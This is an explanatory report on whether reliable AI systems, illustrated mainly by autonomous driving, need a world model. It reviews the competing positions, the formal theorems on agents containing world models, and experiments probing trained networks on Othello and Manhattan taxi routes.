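# Do reliable AI systems need a world model? Evidence from autonomous driving and other high-stakes decisions

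## What a world model is, and what it means for a system to be reliable

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a representation of an environment that a system can use to predict how the environment will change, including in response to the system's own actions. The idea is older than the field. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them, as Zhang, Wald and colleagues recount in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026). Some researchers now hold that an AI system needs a world model to be reliable where mistakes can kill, as in driving or medicine. Others expect that a network trained on enough data will either not need one or develop one without being designed to. People use both "world model" and "reliable" loosely, and much of the disagreement depends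 on what they mean by these terms.

An automated car is driving down a residential street when a ball rolls out from between two parked vans. A child may be running after it.

One way to build the car's software is to train a neural network on recordings of human drivers, so that it turns camera images directly into steering and braking. If the recordings include enough cases of drivers braking for balls, the network will brake too. It needs no representation of children or of why balls move. Another design tracks the ball as an object, predicts that a person may follow it within a second or two, and compares the likely results of driving on and stopping. It then brakes as well, so a bystander would see no difference between the two cars.

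Now suppose that a radio-controlled toy truck rolls out instead, and that the recordings contain none. The first network can only treat the truck like whatever it most resembles in the recordings. If that is litter, which human drivers roll over, the car drives on. The second car brakes if its model connects toys in general with children, but if the model connects only balls with children, it fails in the same way. The first network can also brake when it shouldn't. If a ball bounces across a fenced motorway when a lorry is close behind the car, a network that ties balls to braking may stop hard. A system that predicts consequences can work out that no child is likely to follow the ball and that the lorry would hit the car if it braked hard.

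Neither car brakes for something its sensors miss. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at the robotaxi company Waymo, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much". So an investigator can't conclude from a failure to brake alone that the car lacked a world model.

### Policies, patterns and models

Both cars have a policy, the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The first car's policy works by pattern matching, which means it bases its outputs on statistical regularities in the training data without representing what produces those regularities. The second car's policy uses a world model to get from observation to action.

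Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give the term a mathematical form. Write $s$ for the present state of the environment, $a$ for an action and $s'$ for a state that may come next. The environment has a transition function $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that $s'$ follows when the agent does $a$ in $s$. A world model is any approximation $\hat{P}$ of that function whose error stays within a bound:

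$$|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)| \le \epsilon$$

In the ball scene, $s$ is the street with the ball in it, $a$ is "keep driving", and $s'$ is the street with a child in front of the bumper. A list of current positions is not a world model, because it does not predict what happens next. Having a world model is also a matter of degree, and even a small error bound can allow errors that matter for safety. With $\epsilon$ at 0.05, a model can meet the bound while giving the child no chance of appearing when the true chance is one in twenty.

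An explicit world model is a separate part of the system that engineers can inspect, such as a map with tracked objects and forecasts of their motion. An implicit world model is information about the environment's structure that a network has learned in training, although no part of it was designed to hold that information. Engineers have to run experiments on the network to find out whether it has one.

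A causal model also predicts what would happen if someone intervened to change part of the environment. In recordings of human drivers, hard braking often comes just before a collision, because drivers brake when they see danger. A model that merely extends this pattern could predict that braking makes a crash more likely. A causal model separates the effect of the brakes from the danger that made the driver press them. Yann LeCun, the deep-learning pioneer who now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, describes a world model in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) as a causal model with the form "state, action, next state".

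### Reliability, robustness, assurance

In this report, reliability means how often a system behaves acceptably within a stated operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its maker approves it to drive. A claim of reliability needs to specify the domain because a shuttle that circles a car park at walking pace in dry weather can be extremely reliable there and useless anywhere else. Zhang and colleagues, for example, write that some automated vehicles already operate reliably within limited domains, but they regard unstructured and changing settings as an unsolved problem.

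Robustness concerns what happens to that rate when conditions change. We can't tell from the shuttle's dry-weather record whether it will cope with rain.

Assurance is justified confidence in either. A car may be reliable even if nobody has good grounds for saying so. A thousand miles without a crash is weak evidence of reliability, because a car that crashes on average once every 500 miles has roughly a one-in-seven chance of driving that far without crashing.

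Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for internal models, combines reliability with generality in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). He defines "robust" intelligence as intelligence that can apply what it knows to a wide range of problems, systematically and reliably, and transfer it from one context to another as an ordinary adult would. A car could fall far short of that and still have a low crash rate on the streets where its maker lets it drive, which is the rate that driverless fleets' crash statistics measure.

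### How conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which it operates. The term covers several different problems.

| Type of shift | What changes | Road example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, while the right response to each stays the same | A car with mostly daytime training data drives at dusk |
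| Label shift | How often each outcome occurs, while each looks as it did before | School lets out, and more of the balls have children behind them |
| Concept shift | The right response to the same input | Across a border, traffic from the other side has priority at unmarked junctions |
| Change of dynamics | What follows from an action | Black ice looks like wet asphalt, but the car needs far more distance to stop |
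| Novelty | Inputs of a kind absent from training | A school bus lies on its side across the road |
| Policy-induced shift | The system's own actions lead it where the recordings never went | A small steering error leaves the car half a metre off its lane, where human drivers seldom were |

Of these, a world model helps most with novelty and policy-induced shift, where no recorded response fits and the system has to work out what each available action would lead to. It helps less with dusk, which is mostly a perception problem. When the dynamics change, a world model can do harm. A planner that models the road as dry asphalt, for example, will calculate a braking point that is too late for ice and keep to it. Richens and colleagues accept more generally that the fidelity of its model limits what a model-based agent can do.

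The overturned bus comes from Marcus, who cites an image classifier that recognised school buses in general but missed one tipped over on a snowy road. He also gives a much smaller example that shows the whole mechanism. A multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, is trained to copy binary numbers using only even examples, so 0010 gives 0010 and 1000 gives 1000. It typically copies new even numbers, such as 1110 and 0110, correctly. Given 1111, however, it typically outputs 1110, because every number in training ended in zero and the network learned that the last digit is always zero. A person who sees the same few pairs copies the last digit just like the others.

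The training data fit both rules equally well, and nothing in the network's design favoured the one people pick. This is a problem for attempts to get robustness from data alone. It is weaker evidence that robustness requires a world model, because a network that applied one operation to every column would pass the test without containing a model of anything.

### Four readings of the claim

"Reliable AI needs a world model" can mean at least four things:

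1. The system must contain an explicit world model, as a separate part.
2. The system's network must contain model-like information, in whatever form training has left it.
3. Developers must use a world model to train or test the system, which may then drive without one.
4. The people who judge the system safe must have one. This is the assurer's model: the description of the environment on which engineers or regulators base their judgement.

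A factory press can be very reliable without a world model of its own, though the people assuring its safety need one. Many presses stop when a hand breaks a beam of light. The press predicts nothing, but it stops in time because the engineer who placed the beam worked out how fast a hand moves and how long the press takes to stop. This shows that reliable machines don't always need an internal model, but it doesn't settle the question for cars, because driving is a far more open task than pressing metal.

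News reports about world models most often cover their use in training. Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026) describes how Waymo uses a generator of simulated scenes, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, to train its driving software on events it would rarely or never meet, such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. LeCun would not call this generator a world model. His lecture slides, *World Models* (2026), list simulators, digital twins and video generators among the things that world models should not be. He reserves the term for predictors that work on an abstract description of the scene and take actions as input. The French data protection authority (CNIL) also notes in *From language models to world models* that the definition is still disputed between "understanding the world" and "predicting the future".

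Evidence for one reading does not necessarily support another. If researchers can recover the positions of nearby cars from a network's internal activity, the information is present, but the braking may not depend on it, and the car may not need a separate module. If a policy drives well after training in a simulator, the simulator was useful, but the policy may still be a pattern matcher. A good crash record reflects the performance of the whole vehicle, including its sensors and maps, and does not show which part was responsible.

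A developer who uses a world model for training and testing could also make the opposite error and take more assurance from the simulated miles than they provide. Zhang and colleagues warn that a flaw in a simulated environment passes undetected into every system trained in it and every certification that relies on it. They add that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use.

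### The main positions

LeCun argues for a separate world model. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes an architecture of six modules, with the world model at its centre. The world model fills in what perception has missed and predicts several plausible futures, some of them conditional on actions that another module proposes. LeCun gives the example of a driver who slows at a junction in case the other car runs the stop sign. The system then searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. In his 2026 slides, separate safety "guardrail" objectives also constrain this search.

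LeCun's argument about reliability starts from the long tail, the endless supply of situations that are individually rare. Systems that map situations directly to actions need training for everything they may meet, and no training set covers the tail. A system that predicts consequences and searches for a suitable action can find one for a case it has never seen. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports him telling the audience that acting without that ability "might be dangerous". Gamble's *AI for the Real World* quotes him calling prediction of consequences "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable". LeCun has a commercial stake in this view through AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build such models and which Gamble's article identifies as a portfolio company of the investment firm Zetta.

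One weakness in this argument is that a learned world model also depends on its training data, which has its own rare cases. Search helps on an unfamiliar street only if the model's predictions are accurate there. LeCun's remarks on cars are also milder than his remarks on agents in general. In conversation with James Manyika, he credits automatic emergency braking, which uses convolutional networks to recognise what is in front of the car, with a 40 percent reduction in frontal collisions. That is a safety gain without anything like his six modules, though on a narrow task and with a human driver at the wheel. In an interview, *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*, he grants that fully autonomous cars without common sense are "entirely possible". Since he describes common sense as a collection of world models, this looks like a large concession about driving.

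Marcus makes the broader claim that unless AI systems represent and reason over detailed, structured internal models of the external world, "we won't be able to count on them", particularly when circumstances differ from the training data. He wants systems to repeatedly perceive, update their model and then decide, much as a video game keeps a record of each character's position and health and uses it to work out what happens next. His main evidence was GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is now far out of date, but he was still making his criticism about chess and world models after OpenAI released GPT-5. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, he argues that unusual circumstances, or edge cases, often confound machine learning, and that more complicated domains have more of them.

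Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, took the opposite side in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). As Richens and colleagues summarise it, he proposed that the world is its own best model. A robot that keeps sensing and reacting does not need an internal copy that can go out of date, and intelligent behaviour can emerge from the loop between perception and action. Brooks still allowed some representation, though readers often think he ruled it out entirely. He called that criticism invalid in a later passage, reprinted in a historical study also titled *Intelligence without Representation*: "There can, however, be representations which are partial models of the world." He rejected the traditional scheme, an objective inventory of every object, identified and tracked over time. A car that keeps looking and brakes for whatever lies ahead is close to what he proposed. The child behind the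 van is the hard case for this approach, because the car cannot sense the child at the moment when braking would help most.

Others expect training to produce good enough world models. Their general argument comes from "The Bitter Lesson," an essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Marcus replies that Sutton's examples come from closed tasks such as games and speech recognition, whereas everyday situations have no fixed boundary. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Scott Alexander suggests that people do not have clean world models either, only "complicated messy thought patterns" that come close to one when they work well. If he is right, a network's lack of a tidy world-model module is no objection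 to it. Richens and colleagues go further and prove, under assumptions that matter a good deal, that agents competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model of their environment.

The British self-driving company Wayve bet early on this view, though its approach also includes world models. Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* describes that approach as one end-to-end neural network, together with synthetic data and world models. LeCun has called Wayve and similar start-ups "a little too optimistic" about what data can do. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. He objected that they lack safety guardrails, which is a concern about assurance as much as about world models. Axios observed that the standards Waymo wants the industry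 to adopt would also favour Waymo.

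## Theorems on when a competent agent must model its environment

In 1970, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem supporting the idea that good control requires a model. People often cite the title of their paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", as if it were the result, but their theorem is much narrower.

Conant and Ashby consider a system that can be in various states, a regulator that responds to each state, and an outcome that depends on both. A good regulator keeps the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure unpredictability by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied. A regulator might respond to one state in two ways that produce different outcomes. Its outcomes would vary less if, in that state, it always produced whichever of the two was already more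 common overall. So some regulator with one fixed response to each state does at least as well as any other. Conant and Ashby call this assignment of responses to states a model of the system.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, remark that it takes "some imagination" to draw the popular lesson from this result. They cite a critique by John Wentworth, who points out that the fixed response could be trivial. If closing a valve keeps a tank's water level constant whatever happens upstream, a valve welded shut is a perfect regulator, even though it responds to every state in the same way. Entropy is also an odd measure of success, since a regulator that steered every car into the same wall would score perfectly. A list of responses also doesn't predict anything, so it isn't a world model in the sense of an approximation to the transition function.

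### Agents that cope with changed conditions

Richens and Everitt prove a result closer to the slogan. Their agent makes a single decision in an environment of variables linked by cause and effect. It may observe some of these variables, and its score, called utility, depends on its decision and on the environment. The decision must not affect the environment variables that matter for the score. Labelling an X-ray fits this description, because the label doesn't change whether the patient is ill.

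An electronic sign that warns drivers of ice on a bridge also fits. Freezing air helps cause ice, and the sign affects neither the air nor the ice. Suppose the sign scores 1 if it is lit when there is ice or dark when there is none, and 0 otherwise.

Richens and Everitt represent a distribution shift as an intervention, a change made to a variable from outside, such as holding the air temperature below freezing or lowering it by five degrees. They use "local" interventions, which change a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the values of other variables. They also allow mixtures, in which an intervention is chosen at random. Some shifts don't fit this scheme, such as the arrival of a new variable or a biased selection of cases.

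Regret is the gap between the average utility of the best policy, $\pi^*$, and that of the agent's policy, $\pi$:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

If the best possible sign would be right 95 percent of the time after some shift and this one is right 92 percent of the time, its regret is 0.03. The theorem applies to an agent whose regret stays within a bound after every mixture of local interventions on any of the environment's variables. The task's best decision must also depend on conditions, since otherwise one fixed decision would work in all of them.

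For nearly all such tasks, the agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. The exceptions are finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes how widely the scores vary but not their average. When regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it, and the model may miss weak causal links. If the agent has no regret, its choices determine the model exactly.

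The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Let $p$ be the chance of ice on the bridge when someone holds the air below freezing. The experimenter doesn't know $p$. She covers the sign's sensors and describes a mixture to it: with probability $q$ someone has chilled the air, and otherwise someone has heated the bridge so that there is no ice. Lighting the sign then scores $qp$ on average, and leaving it dark scores $1 - qp$. The two are equal when $qp = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so she varies $q$, notes where the sign switches, and calculates

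$$p = \frac{1}{2q}$$

A switch at $q = \tfrac{2}{3}$ gives $p = 0.75$. She then repeats the procedure with the air held above freezing. If ice is now unlikely, she mixes in an intervention that puts ice on the bridge instead. If the second probability differs from the first, temperature affects ice. The general proof repeats this for each variable, starting with those that directly affect the score and working back to their causes. Richens and Everitt also ran the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, to measure how its errors depend on regret.

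At every step of this procedure, the agent knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt defend this choice by arguing that adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. She knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients, so to make good decisions she needs to know how it affects their diseases and symptoms.

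The argument is sound, but it leaves out how the agent notices the shift. Nobody tells a car that the road has frozen, and a causal model of ice doesn't help if the car mistakes the ice for water. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that a good causal model is enough to find low-regret policies, but this result too assumes the agent knows what has changed.

The theorem also limits how far data can replace causal knowledge. Records of how often two things occur together don't generally show which causes the other. If low regret across all these shifts requires knowing the causal direction, then no training method can guarantee low regret from such records alone. It needs further assumptions or data from changed conditions. A fleet that records driving in many climates and countries does collect some data from changed conditions, so the limit applies only to adding more of the same data.

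### Agents that pursue many goals

In their 2025 paper, Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can observe the current one. The transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from any other through some sequence of actions. The agent is "goal-conditioned", meaning that it chooses an action based on a goal and the history so far.

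In the simplest goals, the agent must reach a given state or take a given action, either now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can be combined into a sequence, whose depth is the number of sub-goals it contains. They can also be combined as alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

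The failure rate $\delta$ measures competence relative to the best possible agent:

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P(\text{best agent succeeds})$$

If nobody could achieve a certain goal more than half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 must achieve it at least 40 percent of the time. The theorem states that if this holds for all goals up to depth $n$, the agent's policy determines an estimate of every transition probability. If the true probability is $p$, the estimate is off by at most

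$$\sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

To see where the estimate comes from, imagine a junction where an attempted turn gets the car into the side road with probability 0.8. Otherwise the car ends up somewhere else and has to drive round to try again. The experimenter can't see inside the agent. She gives it a goal with two alternatives:

- Flash the headlights once, then attempt the turn ten times, with at most $k$ successes.
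- Sound the horn once, then attempt the turn ten times, with more than $k$ successes.

The lights and the horn only make the agent's choice visible. The car can always return to the junction, so the chance of achieving either alternative depends only on the probability of a successful turn. A competent agent should choose the more likely alternative.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ successes | Best agent's first action |
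|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | Horn |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | Horn |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Headlights |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | Headlights |

The experimenter raises $k$ from zero and sees the agent switch from horn to headlights at 8, so she estimates the probability as 8/10, or 0.8. This matches the true probability partly by luck, because a true probability of 0.83 would also produce a switch at 8. The estimate is less precise when the agent is imperfect. With a failure rate of 0.5, the agent could switch only at 8 or 9.

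Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, with one sub-goal for the signal and two for each attempt. For a failure rate of 0.2, the paper's bound is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{20 \times 0.8}} \approx 0.14$$

So the theorem guarantees an estimate somewhere between 0.66 and 0.94. With a thousand attempts, at depth 2,001, the bound falls to 0.014.

Rare events matter more for safety. Suppose an action leads to a collision once in a thousand times. At depth 21 and the same failure rate, the bound is about 0.011, eleven times the probability of the collision. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions while its policy implied that the collision never happens. The agent would have to be competent at goals of depth about 2,500 for the bound to fall to the size of the probability. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not learn some low-probability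 transitions, but in driving, many of the transitions that kill people are of this kind.

They also prove that the result fails for "myopic" agents, which care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. Such an agent has to know which action is best, but not how good it is. If all actions are equally likely to produce the desired state, any choice is optimal, whether that likelihood is 1 percent or 99 percent, so an observer can't infer the likelihood from the agent's choice. An agent can therefore be perfect at one-step goals without its policy revealing any of the transition probabilities.

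Richens and colleagues ran their experiment in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, then extracted transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The average error fell from 0.17, for the least experienced agents and goals of depth 10, to 0.03, for the most experienced agents and goals of depth 200 or more. The procedure worked even though every agent failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's condition. But these agents planned with a world model that the researchers had built into them. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour alone, but it isn't evidence that networks built without a world model acquire one.

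In the paper's title, "contains" means that someone could work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that this doesn't establish that the agent uses them to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would also satisfy the theorem. Of the four readings, the result therefore supports the one about model-like information in a network, but not the demand for a separate module. Experiments, such as those on networks trained on taxi routes, are needed to tell whether a particular network uses such information.

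### What the 2026 papers change

Real agents often can't see the whole state, and many act partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that randomise, the failure rate has to be below one half. An agent that chose between headlights and horn by tossing a fair coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and nobody could learn anything about the environment from its choices. Below one half, the extraction still works, but less precisely. For ten attempts at the junction and a failure rate of 0.2, Cifuentes' error bound is about 0.34, against 0.14 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

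Cifuentes also needs far fewer goals, and his goals have only two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a run of failures. By comparison, "at most eight successes in ten attempts" covers 1,013 different sequences of success and failure. At the junction, an optimal agent would rather try for seven successful turns in a row (probability 0.21) than for one failure (0.20), but would choose one failure over eight successes in a row (0.17). Those two choices are enough to place the probability of a successful turn between 0.797 and 0.812.

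The extension to partial observation is weaker than it sounds. Cifuentes calls it somewhat counterintuitive, because it covers even an agent to which all states look the same. The goals in the theorem refer to the real state of the world, whether or not the agent can see it, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. In the proof, the agent moves at random until it reaches the right state, which it can do without penalty because the goals have no time limit. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the result false.

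He also notes that it does fail if the goals refer to observations instead. An agent that can't see anything could then be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind its sensors. In the example of the child behind the parked van, "no child in front of the bumper" is a goal about the world, while "no child in the camera image" is a goal about observations. An agent that only has to satisfy the second goal has less reason to represent what the van hides. A developer who scores a driving network purely by its camera data may be setting goals about observations without meaning to.

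Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, challenge the assumption of uniform competence. They consider agents that act on the current state and goal, without memory. If such an agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which it does worse than that rate allows. Small faults could add up over many steps. An agent with 99 percent of the best possible chance of success at one step has only 13 percent of it after repeating the step 200 times. The 2025 theorem still holds because it fixes a maximum depth. Richens and colleagues point out that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if its goals are deep enough, but among memoryless agents only an optimal one could keep a fixed failure rate below 1 at every depth.

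Lu and colleagues therefore ask which individual transitions an agent has mastered. In many tasks success depends on a few bottlenecks, such as logging in to a website, and an agent can be quite wrong about everything else. They test one transition at a time, with goals whose difficulty depends on that transition alone. For a failure rate below one half, and with $p$ again the transition's true probability, the error is at most

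$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p\,(1-p)$$

If we take $n$ as the number of trials in their algorithm, ten trials at the junction and a failure rate of 0.01 give a new bound of about 0.05, compared with 0.13 from the 2025 formula. The new bound is much tighter for an agent that is nearly perfect over short horizons. But its second term doesn't shrink with more trials, so the older bound is tighter for a less competent agent with very deep goals.

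This is closer to what someone assessing a car would want, since the car's model of braking distances matters much more than its model of how litter blows around. But the algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input, and the certificate depends on whether that value falls inside the range implied by the agent's choices. The assessor must therefore already know the probability, and can only use the procedure to check the agent's implied model against their own.

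### How far the theorems reach into driving

The 2025 theorem on goal-conditioned agents may not cover robotaxis, even though they accept thousands of destinations. Its proof uses goals such as attempting a turn ten times and succeeding at most seven times, but nobody gives a robotaxi goals like these. Passengers all set it much the same task, which is to reach an address without hitting anything. Richens and colleagues show that competence at a fairly small family of goals is enough for their proof, and they expect that other families would also work, but they haven't shown that ordinary trips are such a family.

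Some of the assumptions also fit driving badly. The 2025 theorem requires that every state be reachable from every other, and the extraction relies on the agent returning to the junction repeatedly, but no sequence of actions leads back from a fatal crash. One could restrict the theorem to situations from which a car can recover, but it would then guarantee nothing about the transitions that end in a death. The theorem also assumes that transition probabilities stay fixed, whereas ice changes the effect of braking. The 2024 theorem handles such changes, but it covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, and a car that brakes or pulls out changes what other drivers do next. Richens and Everitt expect they could extend their proof to decisions that affect the environment.

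Richens and colleagues also show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. Suppose that two features of a street always change together. An agent can rely on this pattern to plan trips there without knowing which feature causes the other, but it needs to know which causes which once someone intervenes on one of them. A car's ability to reach any address in its home city therefore doesn't show that it has the causal knowledge it would need if its environment shifts.

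A car without a good world model could still be reliable. The 2025 theorem implies only that if no sufficiently accurate model can be recovered from an agent's choices, the agent must exceed the permitted failure rate on at least one goal in the set. That goal may be one that no passenger will ever choose, so a car could fail it and still drive safely on every trip it makes. The theorems support LeCun and Marcus on general agents, but much less on a vehicle with one job in a limited area.

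The theorems also give an assessor little help in judging whether a car is reliable. To infer from them that the car contains a world model, the assessor would first have to establish that it's competent across a wide range of goals or shifts, and would then already know most of what they wanted to know about its reliability.

### Succeeding without a forecast

A thermostat is the standard example of control without a forecast. It compares the temperature of a room with a setting and turns the heating on when the room is too cold. It has no model of the weather, the walls or the people opening windows. It works without one because it measures the temperature continually, its errors are small, and it can correct them soon after they appear.

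A thermostat does badly when its actions take effect slowly. A heated concrete floor gives off warmth for hours after the thermostat has switched it off, so the room becomes too hot. If the owner wants the room warm at seven in the morning, the heating has to start while the temperature is still at the night setting, and choosing when to start requires an estimate of how fast the room warms up. The thermostat also fails if the effect of its action is reversed. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat turns the cooler on when the room is cold and makes it colder. Even a controller that had been told about the replacement would need to represent what its switch does in order to cope.

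People catching a ball use a more impressive shortcut, which psychologists call the gaze heuristic. A fielder could in principle estimate the ball's speed, spin and drag and calculate where it will land. Instead, once the ball is high in the air, the fielder looks at it and runs so that the angle of gaze stays constant. If the ball is at height $h$ and horizontal distance $d$ from the fielder's eye, that angle $\theta$ satisfies

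$$\tan\theta = \frac{h}{d}$$

As the ball comes down, $h$ shrinks towards zero. If $\theta$ doesn't change, $d$ must shrink towards zero as well, so the fielder and the ball arrive at the same place. The fielder doesn't need to calculate the effect of a gust of wind separately, because the gust changes the angle and the fielder adjusts.

Similar geometry works at a crossroads. If another car stays at the same angle while it gets closer, the two cars are on course to collide. A system could brake on that cue without working out where either car will be. As with the factory press, a person made the prediction in advance, so the car only has to measure an angle.

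The gaze heuristic fails when the fielder loses sight of the ball or can't run fast enough to keep the angle constant, and it doesn't warn of a wall in the way. The child behind the van combines the first two problems, because the child is hidden at first and the car may then be unable to brake in time. If the child steps out ten metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, the car can stop in time only if it was already travelling at about 32 km/h or less. Whatever slows a faster car to that speed must therefore act before the child is visible.

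That still doesn't require the car to forecast anything. An engineer can give it a fixed rule to drive at 30 km/h past parked vans, and the rule may work very well in an area where parked vans are the main thing that hides children. But it doesn't cover a hedge, a bus at a stop or a queue of traffic in the next lane. The engineer can add a rule for each of these, but the list grows with the range of conditions. If an agent has to do nearly as well as possible under every change to its environment, Richens and Everitt's theorem shows that it needs a causal model. They expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. None of these results shows how wide the range of conditions must be before a list of rules stops being enough.

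## Experiments on whether trained networks contain a map of their world

To test whether a network holds a usable model of its surroundings, researchers usually run experiments in small artificial worlds. They know all the rules of these worlds, so they can compare what the network has learned with the truth.

Many of these studies take their method from Othello-GPT, a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on transcripts of the board game Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Each transcript lists, in order, the squares where the players put their discs. The network is not given the board or the rules, and its only task is to predict a legal next move. In the main version, the training games consist of random legal moves, so the network learns to play legally but not to win (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, *Emergent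 Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023).

Its makers then trained a probe, a small separate classifier that uses the network's internal activity to predict which discs lie on which squares. The probe predicted the discs accurately, so the activity carried information about the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven had learned the board's layout.

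A good probe result is evidence of an implicit world model, but it doesn't show how complete that model is or whether it still works when play becomes unusual.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied navigation in Manhattan, where anyone can check the map. They took pickup and drop-off points from taxi records and placed them on a street network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions, one per intersection. Then they trained transformers from scratch to predict the next direction. The networks received only these sequences, without a map or coordinates.

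The researchers generated the routes in three ways and trained a separate network on each set:

- **Shortest paths:** 2.9 million routes, each the most direct way between two intersections.
- **Noisy shortest paths:** 31 million routes that were the most direct after random changes to street lengths, which imitate traffic.
- **Random walks:** 91 million routes that wander through the city.

All three networks did very well by the usual measures. They produced valid routes for new pairs of origins and destinations 96 to 99 percent of the time. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route in 97 percent of cases.

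Vafa and colleagues argue that a high rate of legal next moves is little evidence that a network has a world model. Suppose Connect Four were played on a grid of seven columns, each 1,000 rows tall, until the grid was full. A program that picked columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are seldom full, yet it would hold no information about the board. Two different positions can also allow the same moves for many turns before their legal moves differ. The researchers therefore compare the whole sequences of moves that can follow each position.

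Their compression test takes two routes that bring a taxi to the same intersection with the same destination. The taxi's legal moves from there don't depend on how it arrived, so the network should accept the same continuations after both routes. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1 percent. The researchers sample 30 continuations after one route, and the pair fails if the network rejects any of them after the other.

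The distinction test compares two situations that differ in the taxi's location or destination, so that some continuations are legal in only one. Recall is the share of these differences in legal continuations that the network's output reflects. Precision is the share of the differences in the network's output that exist on the map.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Position found by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
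|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

To see what these scores mean for a passenger, the researchers then tested the network with detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's turn with another legal one. They chose the replacement at random or, in the "adversarial" version, chose the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. A legal route to the destination always remained. The table gives the percentage of rides that were still valid.

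| Training routes | Detours | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | Adversarial | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

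At a detour rate of 1 percent, the share of valid rides falls by 30 percentage points. The shortest-path routes average about 40 steps, so only about a third of rides include a detour at that rate. This suggests that a single forced turn was usually enough to make a ride invalid.

The noisy set has about 14 times as much data as the shortest-path set, and the network trained on it was much larger, but it did no better on detours. Both sets contain only efficient routes, which seldom cover the situations a taxi faces after being forced off course, whereas random walks pass through them all the time. This mismatch between training and testing is the policy-induced shift described in the opening section, except that here the researchers cause it.

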